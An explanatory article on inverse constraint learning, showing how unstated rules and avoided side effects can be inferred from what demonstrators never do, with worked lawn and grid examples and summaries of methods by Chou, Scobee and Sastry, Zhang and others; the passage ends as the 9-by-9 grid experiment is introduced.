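# Inferring unstated constraints and avoided side effects from what demonstrators never do

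## Why something never done can count as evidence of a rule

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out which rules people or machines obey by watching what they do. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an emerging research topic. A rule that everybody obeys shows up in a recording of their behaviour only as gaps, such as ground nobody walked on, speeds nobody drove at, or objects nobody broke. Many gaps have other causes, so the field's basic problem is to tell which ones come from rules.

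A square lawn, 50 metres on a side, has a paved path around it. Ten people arrive at one corner, one after another, and each wants to reach the opposite corner. The diagonal across the grass is about 71 metres, and the route along the path is 100. All ten take the path, although there is no sign. Is there a rule against walking on the grass?

People cut across lawns when nothing stops them. When Michigan State University expanded its campus in the 1960s, it waited for students to wear tracks into the grass and then paved the tracks (Wallace and Berdahl, 2026, *Trail systems self-organize through individual route optimization*). So ten detours in a row around a lawn need some explanation, and a rule is one possible explanation.

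In the field's terms, the walkers are demonstrators, and each recorded walk is a demonstration. A state is a situation the demonstrator can be in, here a position on or around the lawn. An action is what the demonstrator does in a state, here a step in some direction. The dynamics are the rules by which an action in one state leads to the next state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one corner to the other. The reward is the score that the learner (the program doing the inference) assumes the demonstrator tries to maximise, such as minus the distance walked.

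A hard constraint forbids certain states or actions entirely, and these make up the forbidden set. A soft constraint limits how much or how often something may occur on average. Liu and colleagues express both by assigning costs to events and requiring the expected total cost of a trajectory to stay at or below a threshold ε. If each crossing of the lawn has a cost of 1, then ε = 0 means nobody may ever cross, while ε = 0.05 allows one crossing in twenty walks on average.

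The learner also needs a nominal model, which is its model of the task before it adds any unknown constraints. For the lawn, this is a map that treats grass as ordinary ground. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) give the example of a generic model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never goes above 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s², because of its engine. They count both limits as constraints. This works for predicting where the car will go, but it is less useful for learning what the driver considers off limits, since a bigger engine would remove the cap on acceleration but not the speed limit.

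Rules are inferred from behavior instead of written down mostly because a stated goal leaves them out. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a designer has to specify both what a robot should do and the much larger set of things it should not do, and that people forget the prohibitions because their surroundings already satisfy them. They compare this to the frame problem in AI, in which a description of an action has to include everything the action leaves unchanged. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, add that writing constraints by hand is slow and error-prone, and that many constraints hold whatever the task. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Some constraints are also hard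 to express as a formula. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over.

The goal of a task is often easier to specify than its constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates "do this", which a simple reward can encode, from "do not do that", which has to come from demonstrations. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) considers systems such as power networks, where human operators' decisions may be mediocre but are safe. Inferring the constraints is useful here because an engineer would like to copy the operators' safety and improve on the rest.

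### Other reasons for an absence

The ten walkers may have had no wish to cross. Perhaps the grass was wet, or they wanted to pass a café on the paved side. Something similar happens in Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, where walkers head from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and one of the true constraints forbids the diagonal step up and to the left. None of the 100 demonstrations contains that step, but the algorithm does not list it as forbidden, because a walker heading right would almost never choose it anyway. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the exact principle for a perfectly rational demonstrator. If an action the demonstrator never takes would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's own behaviour, some constraint must forbid it. Otherwise, no constraint is needed to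 explain its absence.

An act can also be missing from the recordings by chance. If people perform it one time in a hundred, there is about a 90% chance that ten recordings won't include it.

The demonstrators may also have been unable to do it. A low fence would keep everyone off the lawn, and so would soft turf if all ten were pushing heavy trolleys. Sometimes the occasion never arises. In one of Shah and colleagues' test rooms, a vase stands far from any sensible route the person could have taken, so finding it intact is almost no evidence of whether she minds broken vases, and the robot walks straight over it.

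Someone watching a visitor who never crosses the lawn can't tell whether the visitor is following a rule or doesn't know that the far side has an exit. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts while a robot wrongly assumes that the shopper can also see a cheaper pack with more peanuts. The robot then infers a preference between the two packs, though the shopper never chose between them.

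Finally, someone may have edited the recordings. Scobee and Sastry assume that every demonstration they receive respects the constraints, since someone selected it as a demonstration. They work out how this selection affects the data when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a certain step leads onto forbidden ground three times in ten, and the editor discards every recording in which that happens. The remaining recordings leave out three tenths of the occasions on which people took the step and never show it going wrong, so a risky step looks safe.

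### How much ten detours weigh

A short calculation shows how far an absence should move the learner. Call p the expected frequency: the chance that a demonstrator would have crossed the lawn on one walk if no rule forbade it. If a hard constraint forbids crossing and everyone obeys, the probability of seeing no crossing in n walks is 1. If there is no rule and the walks are independent, each walk avoids the grass with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The ratio of the two is

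1 / (1 − p)ⁿ

and by Bayes' rule the learner multiplies its prior odds on the rule by this factor.

If half of all walkers would cut across a lawn when no rule forbids it, ten detours favour the rule by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A learner that initially gave the rule a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) would then give it about a 91% chance (odds of 1,024 to 99).

| Expected frequency p | Walks without a crossing | Factor in favour of a rule | A 1% prior becomes |
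|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.9 | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 459 | 101 | 50% |
| 0 | any number | 1 | 1% |

The strength of the evidence depends on p, the chance that a demonstrator without the rule would do the act on a given walk. If p = 0.5, seven walks without the act are enough to multiply the odds of the rule by 100. If p = 0.01, it takes 459 walks, and a factor of 100 only brings a 1% prior to about even odds. If p = 0, the odds don't change, so even a million recordings would provide no evidence of the rule.

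Most of the rival explanations are reasons why p is small. Nobody wanted to cross, nobody could, nobody knew the way: each pushes p towards zero and the factor towards 1. Edited recordings work differently. If the editor removes every crossing, no crossing can appear whether or not the walkers have a rule, so the factor is 1 even where p is large. (If the editor removed them because they broke a rule, the gap is evidence about the editor's rule, which the walkers may not share.)

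The formula also assumes that people choose independently. If ten friends follow whoever is in front, they make one decision between them, and the factor drops from 1,024 to 2. Strangers can also influence each other through the trails they leave. In the simulations of Wallace and Berdahl, each crossing makes the next one easier, and for some layouts of destinations the same settings led to several different stable networks, depending on chance events early on. A strip of grass may therefore be untrodden only because the first few people happened to walk elsewhere.

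The calculation also assumes perfect obedience. If even one of the ten recordings showed a crossing, their probability under a hard constraint would be zero, and that hypothesis would be ruled out. Real walkers don't always obey. *Pedestrian Characteristics That Favor Desire Lines Despite Closure* (2020) reports a survey of pedestrians at a shortcut that had been closed. Between the days just after the closure and a few months later, the number using the shortcut rose fourfold, and a segment making up 40% of pedestrians in the later survey strongly tended to take it. A learner that looked for a hard constraint in the later data would find none. The 40% figure also suggests that p = 0.5 is a plausible guess for an attractive shortcut that hasn't been closed, though one site is weak evidence for any number.

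### Where the expected frequency comes from

A learner can occasionally measure p. Scobee and Sastry, for example, could compare recordings of volunteers crossing an empty floor with recordings made after an obstacle appeared. Usually there is no recording of the world without the rule, so the learner has to estimate p from a model of what the demonstrator wants and can do.

In the usual model, the demonstrator is noisily rational, taking better trajectories exponentially more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β sets how strictly the demonstrator optimises. In a simple case, the walker has only two routes, the 71-metre diagonal across the grass and the 100-metre way round on the pavement. R is minus the effort in metres of pavement, and β is 0.05. If a metre of grass takes 1.41 times the effort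 of a metre of pavement, both routes take the same effort, so the walker picks each half the time, which would give p = 0.5.

The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the grass is to walk on. If it is as easy as pavement, p rises to 0.81 and the same ten detours favour a rule by a factor of about 18 million. If it takes twice the effort, p falls to 0.11 and the factor is 3.3, which raises a 1% prior to about 3%. A learner that assumes grass takes 1.41 times the effort of pavement, when the true figure is 2, will assign a 91% probability to a rule when it should assign about 3%. It can't detect this error from the recordings, because they are the same in both cases.

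The factor of 18 million also holds only if the learner's model includes every other cause that could keep people off the lawn. If the learner allows a 5% chance that, without a rule, some missing cause would have kept everyone off anyway, the probability of ten detours without a rule is at least 0.05. The factor then can't exceed 20, however many people walk round, and a learner that starts with a 1% probability of a rule can't go above about 17%. Past a certain point, more recordings of the same lawn don't help, and the learner needs information about the walkers instead.

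A learner that assumes people had an option they did not have overstates p and infers rules that do not exist. It can also overlook an option they did have, in which case it sets p to zero for that option and cannot find the rule that forbids it. The worst case identified in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* is a list of options so wrong that the learner's estimate of what the person wants moves strongly towards the opposite.

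Newer methods still have this dependence. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat those as examples of what the constraint forbids. This avoids having to crash a real robot to find the limits. But the dynamics model is fitted only to permitted behaviour, and the generated trajectories go where it has the least data. If it wrongly predicts that a robot could have taken a tighter path, the absence of that path from the demonstrations will look like evidence of a prohibition. The paper analyses how errors in the dynamics model affect the inferred constraint, for the case where the learner already knows the constraint's general form.

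### Inferring a constraint and inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older and larger field, infers the reward that a demonstrator's behaviour serves. Inverse constraint learning, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines it, takes the reward as known and infers the constraint the demonstrator satisfies while maximising it. The learner has to hold something fixed, because ten detours around the grass fit "wants a short walk, may not cross" and "dislikes grass" equally well. The two explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change, because somebody who merely dislikes grass will cross it when late for a train. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes worth 10 and 9, where the demonstrator always takes the one worth 9. A learner can explain that choice by forbidding a place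 on the better route, or by attaching a penalty of, say, 2 to it, which lowers that route's value to 8. If the safe route is worth only 7 in another setting, a robot that learned the penalty will take the route worth 8 and go through the forbidden place, while one that learned the hard constraint will still avoid it.

Yue and colleagues tested this in four small grid worlds by transferring what the learner had inferred to versions with larger rewards at the goal and twice as much randomness in movement. The learned penalties led to unsafe routes, but the learned constraints did not. The guarantee they prove covers only hard constraints, and only places that are off limits in both the old and the new environment. Their upper bound on the samples needed is also larger for constraints than for penalties, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each next step's reward relative to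 the current one. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 100.

The two fields are closer than this suggests. Hugessen and colleagues prove that inferring a constraint reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when any positive multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate. Their simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks. A penalty may be enough for a designer who wants to reproduce safe behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

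## Shortcuts not taken: deducing forbidden cells from cheaper routes

A learner that assumes the demonstrator always takes the best permitted route can deduce what is forbidden instead of using probability. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give the learner the cost the demonstrator minimises, the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal, but not the hidden constraint. The learner then searches for trajectories that have the same start and goal, obey the dynamics and control limits, and cost less than the demonstrated one. An optimal demonstrator would have taken a lower-cost trajectory if one were permitted, so each of the trajectories it finds must break a constraint the learner doesn't yet know.

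If the walker in the lawn example minimizes distance, then taking the 100-metre route instead of the 71-metre diagonal means that some part of the diagonal is off limits. One detour is enough to show this, and the other nine add nothing. An optimal walker would always cross if allowed to, so the expected frequency p is 1 and the factor 1/(1 − p)ⁿ is infinite after a single walk.

The conclusion can now be wrong only if an assumption is wrong. If the learner underestimates the effort of walking on grass, or doesn't know about a low fence around the lawn, it will conclude that the grass is forbidden whether or not there is a rule against walking on it.

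### Finding the forbidden cells

The deduction shows that the diagonal breaks a rule somewhere, but not where. The whole lawn may be forbidden, or only a flower bed in the middle. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The values have to satisfy two conditions:

- on every demonstrated route, the sum of O(z) over the route's cells is 0;
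- on every cheaper route, the sum of O(z) over the route's cells is at least 1.

Finding the forbidden cells is an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Suppose one cheaper route crosses cells A and B, another crosses B and C, and a demonstration crosses A. Then A is permitted, so B must be forbidden to explain why the demonstrator didn't take the first route. That also explains why the demonstrator didn't take the second, so C could be permitted or forbidden.

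Usually many forbidden sets fit the demonstrations. To find the cells that belong to all of them, the learner marks one cell at a time as permitted and checks whether any set still fits. If none does, that cell must be forbidden.

The hard part is finding the cheaper routes, because in continuous space there are infinitely many. Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called hit-and-run. A trajectory with 20 positions on a flat surface is described by 40 numbers, so it is one point in a 40-dimensional space, and the cheaper trajectories fill a region of that space. The sampler starts at a point in the region, picks a random direction, moves a random distance along it without leaving the region, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the region.

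For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the region of lower-cost trajectories is an ellipsoid, and the sampler finds where each line leaves it by solving a quadratic equation. For a car, the region can have gaps, so the sampler tries a point on the line and narrows its range after each miss. In the simplest experiment, with a freely moving point, it drew 300,000 trajectories in under 12 minutes on a laptop. With a car model, 10,000 trajectories took two hours. Missing some lower-cost trajectories weakens the result but doesn't make it wrong, because each trajectory only adds a condition. The method requires knowing the dynamics exactly, whereas the 2026 neural method of Zhang and colleagues applies the same deduction with learned dynamics.

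The learner may learn very little from a single shortcut not taken. If the shortcut passes through twelve different cells, and the learner knows only that the start and goal are permitted, any of the ten cells in between could be forbidden. The learner can rule out only the sets of forbidden cells that include none of those ten, which make up one in 1,024 of the possible sets.

The learner can infer much more from a route that differs from the demonstration in only one position. The demonstrator visited all the other positions, so they must be permitted, and if the altered route is cheaper, the new position must be forbidden. That can rule out half of all possible sets of forbidden positions.

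For example, a walker turns the corner of the lawn in two one-metre steps, one to the corner and one past it. The steps cover 2 metres. If the walker had instead stepped on the grass halfway along the straight line between the start and end points, the two steps would have covered 1.41 metres. The walker didn't take this shorter route, so that one spot of grass is forbidden.

### The 5-by-5 grid

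Chou and colleagues show how much a learner gains from the cheaper routes, using a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped set of forbidden cells. Demonstrators can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and the cost is distance. The grid is small enough for the learner to list every cheaper route instead of sampling. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) forbidden sets are possible.

| Demonstrations | Cells shown to be permitted | Sets that fit the demonstrated routes | Sets that also fit the cheaper routes |
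|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, nobody has entered eight of the cells. Judging from the demonstrated routes alone, any of the eight could be forbidden, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of forbidden cells. Only 3 of these sets block every cheaper route that the demonstrators could have taken but didn't.

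Together, the third and fourth demonstrations cut both counts by a factor of 16 because they passed through four new cells. The cheaper routes they did not take ruled out nothing more, so everything the learner found out about which cells are forbidden came from the first two demonstrations.

The three remaining sets agree that six of the eight cells are forbidden. They differ on the other two, forbidding the first, the second, or both. (Both are in fact part of the U.) To tell these sets apart, the learner would need a shorter route that goes through one of the two cells and not the other, and no choice of start and goal on this grid provides one. If one of the cells is forbidden, an optimal demonstrator gains nothing by entering the other, so the other would be missing from the recordings whether or not it was forbidden. More demonstrations won't help as long as the demonstrators minimise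 distance.

### Why the interior stays unknown

The same problem limits what the learner can find out about any forbidden set. Marking every cell that no demonstration has entered as forbidden always fits the data. Changing one of those cells to permitted also fits, unless that cell was the only forbidden one on some cheaper route. So the learner can be certain that a cell is forbidden only if it finds a cheaper route on which every other cell is permitted.

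The positions just before and just after the forbidden one are permitted, so if a single step covers at most Δx, the forbidden position must lie within Δx of permitted ground. The learner can therefore guarantee that a state is forbidden only if it lies in the outer shell of the forbidden set, which is Δx thick. This is the learnability theorem of Chou and colleagues. With one-metre steps, the shell of the lawn is a one-metre strip around the edge, covering 196 of its 2,500 square metres. The learner cannot prove that the other 2,304 are forbidden, however many walks it observes.

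If the whole shell is known to be forbidden, it often doesn't matter whether the interior is too, because anyone who starts outside the lawn and moves in steps of up to a metre has to go through the shell to reach the middle. It matters for a machine that starts inside or moves in longer steps, such as a drone that could land on the grass.

Shorter steps make the shell thinner, and in continuous time it shrinks to the boundary of the forbidden set. A continuous path into the interior passes through a stretch of forbidden points, so the learner can't single out one of them.

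The learner usually can't guarantee even the whole shell. To test one position on the grass beside the middle of a side of the lawn, a route has to step off the path and then straight back. Both path positions are on the same straight side, so walking directly between them is permitted and shorter. A route with only that position on the grass therefore can't be shorter than an optimal demonstration. A single step on the grass saves distance only near a corner, so the area the learner can guarantee is forbidden falls from 196 square metres to about one square metre at each corner. Chou and colleagues found the same gap in their experiment with a U-shaped set in a continuous space, where the guaranteed cells left out ground beside the long straight edges.

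This matters when a robot gets a new task. Suppose a line of stepping stones runs straight across the lawn between the midpoints of two opposite sides, and anyone may use it. A walker going from corner to corner by the stones would cover 25 + 50 + 25 = 100 metres, the same as by the path. The ten detours are therefore compatible with the stones being permitted. A robot that has to get from one end of the stones to the other could save 50 metres by using them, but the recordings don't show whether it may. One recording of a person walking the long way round between the two ends would show that some part of the line is forbidden.

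What can be inferred also depends on how the demonstrator can move. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, there are no cheaper trajectories to learn from. For example, a train stays off the grass beside its track because it can't leave the track, so its route is no evidence of a rule about grass.

Chou and colleagues classify the remaining cells by choosing, from all the sets that fit, the one in which neighbouring cells differ least. In the continuous U-shaped experiment, this recovered the true set with no error. But the forbidden regions in these tests were solid shapes, which suit the assumption that neighbouring cells are alike. The learner could also wrongly mark a permitted area as forbidden if it was surrounded by forbidden ground and no demonstration had gone there.

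For continuous motion, the learner sorts the positions along each trajectory into grid cells. This lets it mark cells in the interior of the forbidden region, but it can also wrongly mark nearby permitted cells unless it checks a position in every cell the trajectory crosses. In the car model experiment, some cheaper routes went through permitted ground that no demonstration had covered, then made up for the extra distance by cutting through the forbidden region. The learner wrongly marked a cluster of cells on the permitted part of these routes.

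A rule about a measurable property can be easier to learn than a rule about places. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to cross hilly ground and would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. Chou and colleagues divided the range of slopes, rather than the map, into cells and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. The learner could then apply the limit to hillsides the robot had never visited, but the method required knowing in advance that slope was the property that mattered.

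### Demonstrators who are not optimal

People often take slightly longer routes than necessary, so a strict deduction would treat every shortcut they missed as forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the best permitted route. A route is then certainly forbidden only if its cost is below 1/(1 + δ) of the demonstrated cost. The diagonal across the lawn has 0.71 times the cost of the detour, so the deduction holds for any δ below 0.41. A learner that allows walkers to be 50% worse than optimal can't conclude anything from the ten detours.

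They tested a version of this on people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees, comparing routes by travel time. They treated a route as certainly forbidden if it took less than 0.9 of the demonstrated time. Between 0.9 and 1, the probability that a route was forbidden fell linearly from 1 to 0, so a route at 0.95 had a probability of 0.5. On a 19-second drive, an alternative would have to save 1.9 seconds to be certainly forbidden. The learner gave each cell a value between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the cell is forbidden. The values along a route had to add up to at least the probability that the route was forbidden.

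The error was the largest in any of Chou and colleagues' experiments. They expected this, since some routes get the wrong label. The 0.9 is also an unmeasured assumption that no driver took more than about 11% longer than the best permitted route. If a driver took 20% longer, a permitted route at 0.83 of the recorded time would count as surely forbidden, and the learner would have to mark some cell along it as forbidden. The error stays unless another driver later goes through the wrongly marked cell, in which case the method drops the faster route that caused it. Scobee and Sastry's method, which ranks constraints by how likely they make the demonstrations, needs no such cut-off.

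A careful person may also take a route far from the best one. Someone who walks round the left side of a pond may not know that the right side is shorter, but the 2018 method would conclude that something on the right is forbidden. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, require only that no small permitted change would improve the route. They also let the learner be uncertain about the cost function.

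Their method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at such a local optimum. Write c(ξ) for the cost of a trajectory ξ, and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 for the unknown constraint, where θ might be the centre and radius of a circular obstacle. Leaving out the terms for the dynamics and other known limits, the conditions are

∇c(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ, θ) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg(ξ, θ) = 0.

The first equation means that any small change that would lower the cost would violate the constraint. The last one means that λ can be positive only where the trajectory touches the edge of the forbidden set. The learner searches for values of θ and λ that satisfy all the conditions for every demonstration, so it doesn't need to sample lower-cost routes.

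The 2020 method doesn't need a grid, which Chou and colleagues had named as the main weakness of the 2018 method. For a robot arm with seven joints, dividing each joint's range into only ten parts would produce ten million cells. The 2020 paper learns constraints for such an arm and for a quadrotor. Assuming a shape also lets the learner infer the inside of an obstacle. Once it knows where the edge of a circular obstacle is, it can fill in the rest from the assumed shape, even though the demonstrations only touch the edge.

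### Rules between moving agents

Many rules concern other people and don't put any particular place off limits. For example, two walkers who keep a metre apart may between them step on every part of a path. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, extend the 2020 method to such rules. They assume that the recorded agents are at a local Nash equilibrium, so no agent could lower its cost by making a small permitted change to its trajectory while the others keep to theirs. The KKT conditions then hold for each agent, and the learner looks for constraint parameters that satisfy every agent's conditions together.

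In a simulation of three quadcopters that had to avoid each other, the joint calculation recovered every parameter exactly. The researchers also tried the 2020 method on one of the quadcopters, treating the other two as moving obstacles with no constraints of their own. The 2020 method failed to find the quadcopter's constraint and wrongly classed the demonstrations as suboptimal. The joint calculation is also fast for simple rules, taking about six seconds for 100 simulated agents that had to keep a minimum distance from each other.

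Several parameter values may fit the same recordings. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a joint trajectory's status, permitted or forbidden, is the same under all the fitting values, that status is correct. Otherwise it remains undecided. In one simulation where the recordings left the minimum distance uncertain, a planner that used a single estimate produced unsafe trajectories, while one that checked against all the fitting values stayed safe.

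They also compared their method with one that represents the rule as a penalty for being close to another agent. Across 100 demonstrations with different starts and goals, the penalty method produced plans that broke the true minimum distance 36% of the time, while the constraint method never did. The comparison favours the constraint method, though, because it was given the rule's form, a minimum distance, and only had to find the number. The penalty had an adjustable weight but no setting for a particular distance.

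The simulated demonstrations were also favourable, because the researchers generated them so that the agents would come right up against the constraint. In tests with two real ground robots, the trajectories did not satisfy the equilibrium conditions exactly, so the learner searched for the parameters that came closest to satisfying them. It recovered a box-shaped constraint less accurately, but the plans were still safe. The proof assumes an exact equilibrium, so it does not explain this result.

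A learner can fit a demonstration perfectly with the wrong kind of rule. In one test, the true constraint was an ellipse, but the learner assumed constraints were boxes and explained the demonstration with no error by combining three boxes.

Some rules between agents cannot be inferred from their behaviour. Suppose one agent must stay at least 1 metre from the other, and the other must stay at least 2 metres from the first. They will never be less than 2 metres apart. The recordings would look the same if the first agent's limit were 1.5 metres, or if it had no limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that no number of equilibrium demonstrations can determine a constraint that is always looser than the rest. If an agent with no limit replaces the stricter one, how close the two come will depend on the first agent's limit, which the learner could not have learned from the recordings.

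## Walking around an obstacle: finding the most likely constraint

Chou and colleagues' 2018 method often finds several forbidden sets that fit the demonstrations equally well, and it chooses among them by preferring solid shapes. Scobee and Sastry instead look for the constraint that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Their method also drops the requirement that demonstrators be optimal or nearly optimal.

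The derivation starts from the noisily rational demonstrator. If β is folded into the reward, the probability of a trajectory ξ with reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over every trajectory that is possible in the nominal model. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A hard constraint C removes every trajectory that breaks it. The others keep the same e^R, but the sum shrinks from Z to Z(C), so each of them becomes more probable. If N independent demonstrations all obey C, their joint probability is

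P(demonstrations | C) = e^R(ξ₁) × … × e^R(ξ_N) / Z(C)^N

and if even one of them breaks C, it is zero. The learner knows the reward, so the numerator is the same whatever the constraint. Only Z(C) can change. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C) that doesn't exclude any demonstration.

If p(C) is the share of trajectories in the nominal model that would break C, then Z(C) = Z × (1 − p(C)). Adding the constraint therefore multiplies the probability of the demonstrations by 1/(1 − p(C))^N. This is the same factor as in the lawn calculation, but p now comes from a model of the whole task, so the learner can compute it for many possible rules and compare them. The best constraint rules out as much expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

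### Three routes across a park

Suppose a park has a short, a middle and a long route, with rewards −2, −3 and −5, and all ten recorded walkers take the middle one. With no rule, the model predicts that 70.5% of walkers will take the short route, 25.9% the middle one and 3.5% the long one. The learner can then compare four explanations.

| Banned routes | Z(C) | Chance that one walker takes the middle route | Chance that all ten do | Likelihood multiplied by |
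|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 25.9% | 1 in 720,000 | 1 |
| Short | 0.057 | 88.1% | 28% | about 200,000 |
| Long | 0.185 | 26.9% | 1 in 500,000 | 1.4 |
| Short and long | 0.050 | 100% | 100% | about 720,000 |

Banning the short route explains nearly everything. Banning the long route explains almost nothing, because few people would have taken it anyway.

But the explanation that bans both has the highest likelihood. Once the short route is banned, the model expects about 12% of walkers to take the long one, so its absence from ten walks multiplies the likelihood by another 3.6. That is weak evidence, but a maximum-likelihood learner still adds the second ban because any increase is enough. Banning something nobody did can never lower the likelihood. If the learner can combine bans freely, the highest-likelihood answer always forbids every state and action missing from the recordings.

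Scobee and Sastry point out this trivial solution themselves. It arises partly because they assume that all constraint sets are equally probable before the learner sees any data. If a learner instead started with a 1% probability that the long route was banned, the ten walks would raise that probability only to about 3.5%, even if the learner already knew that the short route was banned.

### Choosing one constraint at a time

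One remedy is to let the learner choose only from a list of plausible rules. An engineer who knows the system could write or compute this list. Scobee and Sastry mention earlier work that derived a family of likely unsafe sets from a machine's dynamics. Restricting the choices keeps the learner from inferring strange rules, but it will also miss any rule left off the list.

Another approach is to penalise larger sets of banned items. Liu and colleagues write this as maximising log p(C) − α|C|, where |C| is the number of banned items and α is the penalty for each. This is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. A 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves and two special features has 91 items that could be banned, and more than 10²⁷ ways of combining them.

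Scobee and Sastry avoid the combinations by adding constraints one by one. Each candidate bans a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property that some steps have, such as crossing grass). The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Compute how often a demonstrator would break each candidate constraint, given the bans already chosen.
2. Discard every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
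3. Add the remaining candidate with the highest expected frequency.
4. Repeat until a new ban improves the fit too little.

Each expected frequency should be the proportion of walkers who visit a cell at least once. An existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning counts the expected number of visits instead, so a walker who crosses the same cell three times counts as three. Scobee and Sastry's version moves the whole population of imaginary walkers forward one step at a time and tracks how many have already met each feature, so each walker counts only once per feature.

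Picking the best candidate at each step may not give the best combination, but a result for the classic problem of covering as much as possible with a limited number of sets gives the method a guarantee. After i picks, the bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i bans would remove. This fraction is 100% for one pick, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

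The guarantee is about how much expected behaviour the bans remove, and a false ban can remove a lot of it. For example, a park might have five routes, A to E, with all the demonstrators using E. Without any rule, A and D would each attract 18% of walkers, B and C 22% each, and E 20%. A forbidden flower bed lies across A and B, another lies across C and D, and a permitted strip of gravel lies across B and C. Banning either bed removes 40% of the expected walks, while banning the gravel removes 44%, so the algorithm bans the gravel first. It then bans one bed, bringing the total to 62%, which is within the guarantee even though banning just the two beds would have removed 80%. If it continues, it bans the other bed too, but it never lifts the ban on the gravel. More recordings of the same trip won't help, because every route over the gravel also crosses a flower bed.

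Comparing candidates by expected frequency also favours broad rules. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) note that a larger region tends to look more likely than a smaller one because it can explain more of a demonstrator's detours. They recommend candidates of equal size. Scobee and Sastry put single cells, moves and features on one scale. They count this as an advantage because a learner can weigh "never step here" against "never move diagonally". But a feature may cover many cells, and a ban on it then starts with a higher p for that reason alone.

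### When to stop

The algorithm decides when to stop using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the distribution in the demonstrations. If a new ban would lower the divergence by no more than a threshold d, the algorithm leaves it out and stops. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it depends only on the relative frequency of each trajectory, whereas the probability of a whole set of demonstrations also depends on how many there are.

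If the demonstrations obey the new ban, adding it lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p), where p is the expected frequency of the banned act. With a threshold of d on this drop, the algorithm therefore accepts a ban whenever p is above 1 − e^(−d). A permitted act with exactly that frequency would be missing from N recordings by chance with probability e^(−dN).

| Threshold d | Expected frequency needed for a ban | Chance that such an act is missing from 10 recordings | From 100 recordings |
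|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.7% | practically zero |

At d = 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry settled on, the algorithm would ban both unused routes in the three-route park. Banning the long route lowers the divergence by 0.127, and would do so even after a single recorded walk, when the route's absence is very weak evidence. The threshold determines when the learner stops adding bans, but it doesn't account for how much data supports each one. A rule that required each ban to multiply the likelihood by at least 100 would account for this. With ten recorded walks, it would ban an unused route only if the route's expected frequency was at least 37%. With a hundred, the minimum would fall to 4.5%.

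### The 9-by-9 grid

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on the simulated grid, where walkers go from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Walkers can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and the reward is minus the distance. Some cells produce a "green" or a "blue" feature when a walker acts in them. The true rules include bans on a feature and on certain moves and cells. The algorithm is given the grid and the reward but none of these rules.

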